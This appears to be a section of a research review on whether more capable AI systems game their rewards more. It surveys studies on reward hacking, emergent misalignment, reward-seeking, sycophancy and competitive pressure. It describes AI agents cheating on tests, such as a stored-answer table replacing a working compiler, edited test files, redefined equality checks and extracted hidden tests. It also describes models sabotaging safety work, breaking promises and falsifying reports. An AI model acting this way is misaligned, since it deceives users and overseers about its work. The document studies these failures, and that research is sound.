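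Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gaps between their visible and hidden scores were smaller. The measure of strength was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is a rough guide to programming ability. Anthropic's Claude Code agent still had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points. The larger gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

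Giving the agents more attempts often widened the gap. The most striking case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Early in one search, the agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test to a stored answer. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the table had the higher visible score, the search kept it and discarded the partly working compiler. This is best-of-n selection with a broken grader, as in the scoring bug example.

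But deliberate tricks like this were rare. Most of the gap came from programs whose features worked separately but not together. Adding visible tests for combinations of features shrank the gap for one database from 35 points to 9, but widened it for the compiler by 25 points.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) looked more directly at size by using RL to train four language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in small grid worlds. In one of these, a simplified boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. At every size, the trained agents stepped back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned about 22 visible points and almost none on the hidden score, where an agent that completed laps could have earned about 50.

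In a second world, a short cut runs through a forbidden square, and the visible score deducts points for using it only when a supervisor is present. The hidden score always deducts them. After training, the model with 7 billion parameters typically reached about 25 visible and 10 hidden points, and the one with 14 billion reached about 40 and 25. The gap was about 15 points for both, but the larger model did much better by the true standard. Somebody who looked only at the gap would see no progress, and somebody who looked only at the hidden score would see a great deal. (The largest model's training had not finished, so its figures are provisional.)

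None of the models had such a gap before RL. Çağatan and Zhao attribute it to the models understanding the grid well enough from the start to find the nearest points at once, so that they never try the laps that would have earned more. Greater capability does not always lead to this behaviour. Without any training in the grid worlds, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger reasoning model, worked out from the layout alone that it should complete laps and scored 48 on the hidden measure. In the same test, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth over one arrow and scored 13.

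The main results fall into no single pattern:

| Study | What it measured | Trend with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | True reward under nine flawed rewards | Falls in five cases as networks grow, suddenly in four |
| Gao and colleagues | Gap between proxy and true reward at equal KL divergence | Almost no difference between two sizes |
| Thaman | Share of runs that used a shortcut when an honest solution existed | No clear trend; higher in models trained mainly by RL |
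| Zhong and colleagues | Share of impossible tasks that models passed | Generally rises; lower in newer Claude models |
| Gabor and colleagues | Share of contest problems that models gamed | No trend over time; falls among Anthropic's reasoning models |
| METR | Detected cheating on software tasks, many of them long | Highest in a model that was new in June 2026 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Visible test score minus hidden test score | Smaller gap in stronger models |
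| Çağatan and Zhao | Visible reward minus hidden reward after RL | A gap at every size, with no steady trend |

### Why the trends disagree

Part of the conflict arises because a fixed set of tasks becomes easier as models improve. Suppose a model games half of the tasks it can't solve honestly and none of the others. If it can solve 60% of a benchmark honestly, its exploit rate is 20%. A successor that can solve 90% has an exploit rate of 5%, even though it still games half of the tasks it can't solve. Once people give the successor harder tasks, of which it can solve only 60%, its exploit rate returns to 20%.

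Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out this explanation for the falling rates they found. It also fits the results from Thaman's harder variants, which gave the agents more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including the two that had previously shown no exploits. The increases for those two are too small to be convincing on their own, but a rise in all 13 is hard to attribute to chance.

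Impossible tasks remove this effect because no model can solve them honestly, so it matters that stronger models generally cheated more on them. But passing a contradictory test can take skill, so part of the increase may come from stronger models being better at cheating rather than more willing to try. The newer Claude models cheated less, which shows that training can outweigh either influence.

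Training also makes the effect of capability hard to isolate, since developers have made many recent models more capable by giving them more RL. In Thaman's benchmark, gaming rates for OpenAI's models rise steadily from 0.9% for GPT-4o through o1, o3-mini and o4-mini to 11.8% for o3. That rise could reflect greater capability, but the reasoning models in the series also had much more RL. Anthropic's rates fell from 3.9% to 0% between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 4.5 models, even though ability rose. Nobody has yet published an experiment that separates the two effects by giving models of several sizes the same RL and then testing them on tasks matched to their ability. Çağatan and Zhao come closest, but they use toy worlds and models far below the frontier.

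The exceptions also differ between studies. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor found more gaming in more capable models, except among GPT models, whereas in ImpossibleBench the exception was Claude. If capability had a strong effect of its own, the pattern would probably be more consistent. These reversals seem to come more from differences between developers and between the kinds of cheating each test permits.

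Finally, some measures count incomplete work as gaming. An honest but mediocre programmer could pass SpecBench's visible tests and fail the hidden ones. Better models have smaller gaps between the two scores, as we would expect from their greater skill alone, so the trend is weak evidence about their willingness to cheat. Definitions also affect results within a single study. When Gabor and colleagues had GPT-5 judge Claude Sonnet 4's solutions, it flagged 4.5% as strict reward hacking, but 25.3% when it also counted partial methods that happened to suit the tests.

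SpecBench is still relevant to the wider claim, which doesn't depend on intent. A developer who relies on visible tests gets a broken database whether or not the model meant to cheat. The benchmark's results suggest that a given set of tests is more trustworthy when a more capable model writes the same program, but less trustworthy when the program is larger. People tend to ask stronger models for larger programs, so in practice the two effects work against each other.

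### When an exploit is easier than the honest solution

Thaman argues that a model exploits the scoring when doing so is simpler than solving the task, given how the model searches for solutions. In the log-searching task, the shortcut took two steps and the honest solution took eight. The harder variants raised the median number of tool calls for honest work from 12 to 23 but left the shortcuts unchanged, and exploit rates rose.

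How difficult an exploit is also depends on how well the designers protect the scoring. Thaman tested this by hardening the environment, which included hiding files the agent did not need, protecting the grading code, checking each step separately and rejecting output in the wrong format. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. (The plain average of the 13 published rates is about 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably comes from a different mix of runs.) Protecting the grading boundary was the most effective single measure and cut exploits by 41.5%, but the measures worked much better together.

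This is the strongest evidence here that exploit rates depend on the environment as well as the model. It also suggests that many of today's exploits are opportunistic. The baseline followed the common practice of keeping test files in a folder the agent can read. Moving them out of reach prevented much of the exploitation without making the models less useful. Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

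Another of Thaman's results shows a sudden shift of a different kind from those in the traffic simulation. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose slowly up to four tasks and then jumped at five. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Up to then an agent can confirm that its work is right, and afterwards it has to submit without knowing. The agents themselves did not change at that point, so a jump in gaming need not mean that a model has crossed a threshold of capability. (Thaman ran only five chains of each length per model, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.)

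According to the complexity account, the effect of capability depends on whether honest work or exploiting the grader gets easier faster. A model that programs better needs less effort to do a task properly, but also less effort to understand the grader and find its weak points. On routine tasks, the first change may well matter more, making exploits rarer. On tasks at the edge of a model's ability, honest work remains hard by definition, while attacking the grader keeps getting easier unless somebody improves the grader. Exploit rates would then fall on old benchmarks but be high on new, difficult ones, which is roughly what researchers have found.

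But cost can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 faced the same shortcuts, solved about the same share of the tasks and behaved very differently. Unless o3 found honest work much harder than its success rate suggests, the two models must differ in how readily they take a shortcut that both could find. In ImpossibleBench, too, a few sentences of instruction changed GPT-5's behaviour almost completely without making either route any easier. Training and instructions seem to set how much easier an exploit has to be before a model will use it. (Whether a habit of cheating learned on one task spreads to others is a separate question.)

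### Frequency, sophistication and harm

The evidence that gaming becomes more sophisticated is more consistent than the evidence that it becomes more frequent. The early RL agents found exploits by trial and error. Rogero describes tests by Anthropic in March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and searched online for the encoded answers. It recovered them in two runs and failed in sixteen. Sol's hidden code for extracting secret tests required a similar understanding of how the scoring worked. The early agents could not have done either, no matter how much training they received.

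The variety of cheating methods differs between developers as well as between model generations. Zhong and colleagues classified the cheating they found on tasks with contradictory tests. Claude models mostly edited the test files. GPT-5 and o3 also used less obvious methods, such as redefining "equal" so that any comparison succeeds, or counting how often a test had called a function so as to give a different answer the second time. Making the test files read-only prevents models from editing them but doesn't stop the other methods.

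Studies can also undercount cheating when it is more sophisticated. When Zhong and colleagues had language models look for known cases of cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of them in the contest problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger software projects. If stronger models do more of their cheating in complex projects, where it is harder to detect, the true rate could rise while the detected rate stays flat.

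Users care most about harm, which these studies measure less than anything else. ImpossibleBench counts correcting an obviously wrong test as cheating because the instructions forbade editing tests, although many users would be grateful for the correction. The compiler that could not compile anything would count the same, as one case. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) tries to separate such cases by rating incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and what it did to avoid detection. Applying ratings like these to models of different strength on tasks of matched difficulty would test the claim about severity much better than exploit rates can.

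## Whether more capable systems carry wrong goals into new situations

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might cheat only on those tests, or it might pursue a broader aim in its other work. The second outcome would be a form of goal misgeneralisation, and greater capability could plausibly make it either more or less common.

### How capability could push either way

A more competent system changes its surroundings more, and so can put itself in new situations. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that earned reward by chopping trees in a small world where trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to leave enough of them uncut. But the agent was so unskilled at first that chopping faster always earned more reward, and its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became skilled, it cleared nearly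 all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. In a version where a cleared forest never grew back, it could not recover.

Competence also makes a wrong goal more harmful. In another of their experiments, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and it learned to do this by following an expert bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and collected repeated penalties, even though it could see its own rewards. An agent that did nothing would have scored about zero. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did less harm.

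A third reason is that a more capable system can represent more of the goals that fit its training. A language model could learn the goal "do whatever the grader rewards", but the CoinRun agent couldn't have, because it had no concept of a grader.

However, developers usually train more capable systems on a wider range of situations, which can rule out wrong goals. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and let them pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen periods without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

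A better grasp of what users intend should also help. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then did a sum. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had picked up the goal of asking at least one question first. A current frontier model would be unlikely to do this.

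Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

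MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found the same effect when models learned to cheat through RL. The models read factual material about reward hacks, then trained on coding tasks whose scoring they reliably learned to exploit. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, note that the models began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including trying to sabotage safety work. They had not been rewarded for this other misbehaviour. The timing suggests that the models changed in one broad way rather than learning several separate skills. But the reading material made the hacks easy to find, so the experiment is better evidence of what happens once a model learns to cheat than of how often ordinary RL leads to cheating.

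The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards good answers to chat-like prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out a task by taking actions. As in CoinRun, the training examples did not separate the intended goal from a narrower one, here "behave well in conversations".

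### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, then remove this permission afterwards. The model still learns to cheat on the training tasks, but the cheating spreads less to other behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues put the reduction in emergent misalignment at 75% to 90% and note that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

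MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that giving a model permission to cheat keeps the cheating from leading to other bad behaviour because models learn from human text that cheats tend to be bad in other ways too. A model that cheats against its instructions gets evidence, in effect, that it is that kind of character, which it doesn't get when it cheats with permission.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this remedy and two others, and found that each could leave conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt contains some cue from the training. In the simplest case, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

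Inoculation had a similar weakness. In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were individually harmless but matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of tests that used the same answer format as the training data. The researchers then trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and tested without it. Seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases, as did some prompts that shared only a few words with the original.

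Later work gives some idea of which prompts do this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when it puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and that this predicts revival better than similarity of wording does. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training and tied it to an invented word. Every prompt containing the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an ordinary English synonym often did too.

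Most of the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues trained models to imitate text from elsewhere, whereas in RL a model learns from its own attempts. When they trained GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers, it gave 11.6% misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt and none under harmless prompts. Training on another model's answers instead gave a rate of 21.6% under the inoculation prompt. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate under that prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's training used both the model's own attempts and written reasoning, so the gap there is probably smaller than in the Hitler experiment, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test RL itself.

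The remedy still seems worth using because it greatly reduces misbehaviour under ordinary conditions. Its main danger is that a model can pass every standard test and still misbehave in response to a cue that nobody thought to test.

### Learning to serve the grader

Of the wrong goals a model could learn, reward-seeking fits training best, because it earns high reward in any environment whose grader the model can predict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader gap described earlier to test whether OpenAI's o3 moved towards this goal during RL.

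The researchers conveyed the grader's preference through invented documents rather than stating it in the prompt, because capable models tend to recognise a stated preference as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, noticed the conflict between grader and user and sided with the user because it suspected an evaluation. The documents had to give two authorities opposing preferences because, when they covered only one, models assumed that the others agreed with it. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

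To check the method, they trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could identify which version was which. It mostly could, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

o3's grader gap rose whether the authority opposing the grader was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law, which served as a control. These results are averages over 14 sets of coding tasks and three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The trend was clear in short Python problems and the promise-keeping task, but mixed in two of the other main sets.

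The results on honesty are more worrying. In the promise-keeping task, where the model can finish the job only by breaking its word, the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
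| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at a rate close to this 87% before it read any of the documents, so it may already have assumed that finishing the task was what counted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that RL can strengthen reward-seeking, but it comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of reward-seeking in other models. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders over training without writing this reasoning down, and that suppressing its internal representation of the grader lowered its reward.

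A toy model of RL suggests when such a habit would spread. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts start from the question of what the grader wants, and the rest rely on skills specific to the task. If the first kind earns g more reward on average, one training environment pushes the log-odds of p up at a rate of p(1 − p) × g, as with the coding agent and the faulty test. But thinking about the grader can help in every environment. If the habit carries over fully between n environments, the push becomes

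n × p(1 − p) × g.

The advantage g does not last, because the model eventually masters each task's own skills. Suppose g is 0.2 for the first 10 units of training time in each environment and 0 after that, and p starts at 1%. Training on 10 environments then raises p to only about 1.2%, training on 40 raises it to about 4%, and training on 60 raises it to about 89%. If p starts at 0.1% instead, it takes about 500 environments to reach 50%.

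Capability affects both p and g in this model. A system that knows more about how developers train AI will probably start with a higher p, and one that predicts graders better will have a larger g. The model also gives a reason why broader training may not solve the problem. More varied training removes goals tied to one cue, such as running to the right, but it favours a goal that scores well everywhere. The usual fix is to add examples on which the wrong goal scores badly, but no such examples exist for a system that predicts its grader perfectly.

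All this holds only if task skills carry over less well than thinking about the grader does. If they carried over equally well, the AI system would master them n times as fast, g would disappear n times as soon, and variety would make no difference. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of transfer in real training runs before they could use the theoretical model to predict anything.

### Loophole-finding as a general skill

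A model could also carry over a skill at finding loopholes without having a general goal of pleasing graders. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with loopholes built in. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were right. When checks were rare, it learned to report success every time. In another, the model could edit the field that held its score. A third game rewarded word overlap in summaries, and a fourth rewarded safe behaviour only when a prompt's writing style suggested a test.

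Models that had learned one exploit could often use another or learned it faster, and student models trained on a cheating model's output cheated more. The published abstract, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, reports that models "often" learned the exploits, which is a little more cautious than the "consistently" in the earlier abstract, *Capability Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk*.

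*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) found transfer in a more realistic setting. The researchers used RL to train models to find loopholes in historical regulations, and closed each loophole once a model found it. They then tested the models on invented rule books with planted loopholes. The best version found over 15 percentage points more of these loopholes than models trained directly on such rule books.

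A regulator might want a model that is good at finding loopholes, so the skill is not a wrong goal in itself. It becomes part of the problem if the model also looks for loopholes where nobody has asked for them, as the student models in IBM's experiments did.

### When good behaviour spreads

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might spread good behaviour too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's RL data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of ordinary RL. It did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that others had built independently, and significantly worse on three. Across all 53, it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher.

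In a stricter experiment, all the conversations in the 5% were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400, which is a large gain, but it still cheated a lot.

The rewards caused the improvement. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant gain on any of the ten tests they checked. Greater caution explains at most part of the effect. The model refused more requests in the alignment tests (23.9%, up from 13.2%), but it also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused. It might also have learned to recognise tests. On prompts drawn from real use, which are harder to recognise as tests, it still improved on 14 of 16 tests, but by only 3.6 points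 on average.

Training on documents about good behaviour had much less effect. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. During mid-training, the stage between initial training and RL, OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and a second on documents about systems that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then had the same RL in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

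On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chat tests, the two copies that had read the documents did at least as well as the one that had not, and which kind they had read mostly made no difference. On agentic tests, the three copies' averages were statistically indistinguishable. Continued RL had a larger effect than the documents.

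Both studies suggest that behaviour in new situations depends heavily on what RL rewards, and therefore on the quality of the grader. But the second study tested only one set of fictional scenarios, and other documents may work better. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Anthropic researchers trained models on explanations of why certain behaviour is desirable. Some of the benefits lasted through later RL.

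### Steady pursuit or scattered error

So far this section has treated failures as the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model may also fail because it does something different each time, with no goal behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of failure dominates as models grow and tasks get harder. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

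error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error due to variance, so a model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0.

The scattered share of errors rose with the length of the reasoning in every frontier model they tested, on both science questions and software repairs. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less scattered on easy questions and somewhat more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong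 goal.

Critics objected to this conclusion. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that a model with tiny errors could count as highly incoherent and still be dangerous. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for consistency across repeated attempts, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the result about reasoning length, because a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The result would then reflect the questions rather than the models.

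The arithmetic supports the first critique. Suppose a model passes a software test with probability q. Its average squared error is 1 − q, of which (1 − q)² is bias and q(1 − q) is variance, so the share due to variance is q. This means 90% of the error counts as scattered if the model passes nine times in ten, but only 10% if it passes one time in ten. A model that improves evenly across its tests therefore looks more scattered by definition.

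If we apply the same formula to the promise-keeping task and treat all the runs as attempts at one task, 87% of the late o3 version's error was systematic when the model believed the grader rewarded finishing, compared with 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. How consistently the same model fails can therefore depend on what it believes will earn reward.

Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had essentially correct objectives. When an objective is badly specified, they expect the steady part of the error to dominate as models improve, because a better model comes closer to what the objective rewards and moves further from what people wanted. Their results are therefore a reason to worry less about strange goals that arise by chance, but not about flawed graders.

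### Capability and training as separate causes

In 2022, Shah and colleagues asked for research on how goal misgeneralisation changes with scale. Most of the experiments since then have varied training instead:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Did capability vary? |
|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | RL on exploitable tasks, safety training, permission to cheat | Not as a separate factor |
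| Dubiński and colleagues | Training data and prompts | Only between a few different models |
| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of RL | Yes, but together with training |
| IBM Research | RL in games with loopholes | Yes, but together with training |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 5% of the RL data | Slightly, as a side effect |
| OpenAI | Documents read before RL | No |
| Hägele and colleagues | Model size and length of reasoning | Yes |

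IBM Research reports that exploits become more frequent as capability increases, but a model with more RL training has also had more chances to find loopholes and be rewarded for using them. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions of o3 were better at absorbing the invented documents, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. Neither explained the trend. This makes a real change in the model's aims more likely, but it doesn't show whether greater skill or more reward during training caused the change.

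The few comparisons between models offer weak evidence at best. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on the same mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. With a coding cue in the prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. In another experiment, both models learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. When later given a similar cue, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 7.1%. The newer model carried more of the bad behaviour into new topics in both experiments, but the two models differ in many ways besides capability.

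By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits in OpenAI's released models rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, as capabilities and safety training both advanced. Openness to correction remained one of the weaker traits.

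## Which new sources of pressure have appeared in practice

Most of the experiments above gave a system one flawed measure at a time. A commercial model faces several, because its developer combines many training rewards, chooses which version to release and then exposes it to users and other AI systems. Since 2025, some of the sources in the earlier classification have caused public failures, and researchers have reproduced others in the laboratory.

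### Users' approval

In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company trains its models by RL on a weighted mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward, which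 had been limiting flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the primary reward and gains 2 on user approval, and approval has weight w in the total. Flattery then changes the total reward by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1,

which is positive only when w is above one third. Two changes that each add 0.2 to the weight of approval would be harmless separately, but together they would make flattery pay. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI calls its own explanation an early assessment.)

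User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those it used for launch decisions measured flattery. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it because of their reaction, even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The trial therefore had the same bias as the new reward. Removing user ratings from training would not have fixed the launch decision, so the ratings and the trial were separate sources of pressure, even though both reflected what users like.

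Even a weak model can flatter its users, but capability mattered because it made people rely on the answers. OpenAI says many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen less of a year earlier.

### Habits passed between model generations

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to the reward for an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without these words, and the Nerdy reward scored the answers with them higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

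ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of its answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others. But during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but RL spread the habit to other answers.

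Reusing a model's outputs as training data can carry its habits into later models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. That model launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

A toy model shows when such a loop would get out of hand. Suppose RL multiplies the frequency of a word by m, and a share s of the next model's fine-tuning data comes from the trained model, while the rest uses the word at its original frequency of 1. If one generation starts with frequency x, the next starts with

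(1 − s) + s·m·x.

With m = 2 and s = 0.25, the starting frequency levels off at 1.5. With s = 0.75, it passes 4.5 after three generations and keeps growing, because s·m is greater than 1. Correcting the reward sets m to 1, but the next generation still inherits a share s of the excess. So a developer who wants to remove the habit quickly also has to clean the data.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop it from mentioning goblins. The evidence that the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality is fairly direct. The evidence for the loop between generations is weaker, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reused outputs.

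This source of pressure depends partly on capability, because developers only reuse outputs that are good enough to learn from. The goblins did no real harm and were unusually easy to find, since anyone can search for a word. A slight tendency to overstate results could spread in the same way and be harder to notice.

### Competition for an audience

User ratings measure whether people liked an answer, but in a market a message also has to beat a competitor's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win such contests in selling electronics, campaigning for election and posting about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, picked the better one, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. A second method, "text feedback",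 also trained the model to predict what the audience thought of each message.

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but the simulated audience chose based only on the messages, so a false claim hurt a model's chances only if it sounded false. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed a reported death toll of at least 78 to 80.

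These are the results for text feedback, with GPT-4o judging how many messages were harmful:

| Setting and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Type of harm measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
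| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known figure from the experiments is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, for Qwen on social media. The starting rate was low, so this amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Some of the other paired headline figures come from different training runs. For example, the abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with that sales gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7%.

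The models also traded honesty for success less consistently than the paper's title suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but barely more successful, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. Still, harm rose in most cases, and the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained version's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

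Models this small are far below the frontier, so competitive pressure doesn't need a capable system. Such pressure also doesn't always reward harm. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose memes to post in a simulated market where upvotes were the currency. When the prompt made an agent's survival depend on reaching a target, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. But six of the ten earned lower returns, and in tournaments the more ethical agents finished higher overall. Moderators in the simulation removed some harmful posts, so this result partly reflects how strict the designers made the moderation.

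Sakib and colleagues found some of the largest increases in highly capable models. GPT-5.1 went from 39% to 61%, for example. But the weaker Gemma3-12B chose harmful memes most often under both conditions, at 79% and then 90%, and had little room to get worse. (The percentages seem to rest on only a few dozen choices per model, so the ranking is uncertain.)

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) also found no link with capability. In its simulated market, AI agents ran competing businesses over a long period and emailed one another. The paper classifies 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly because of false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when they were short of stock or had just received one. Capability rank did not predict which agents sent or received them.

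### Prompts as the thing optimised

Developers can also leave a model unchanged and optimise its system prompt, the standing instructions they give it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) studies a method called GEPA, in which one model attempts tasks under a given prompt and another reads the attempts and their scores, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, it joins a pool from which later rewrites start.

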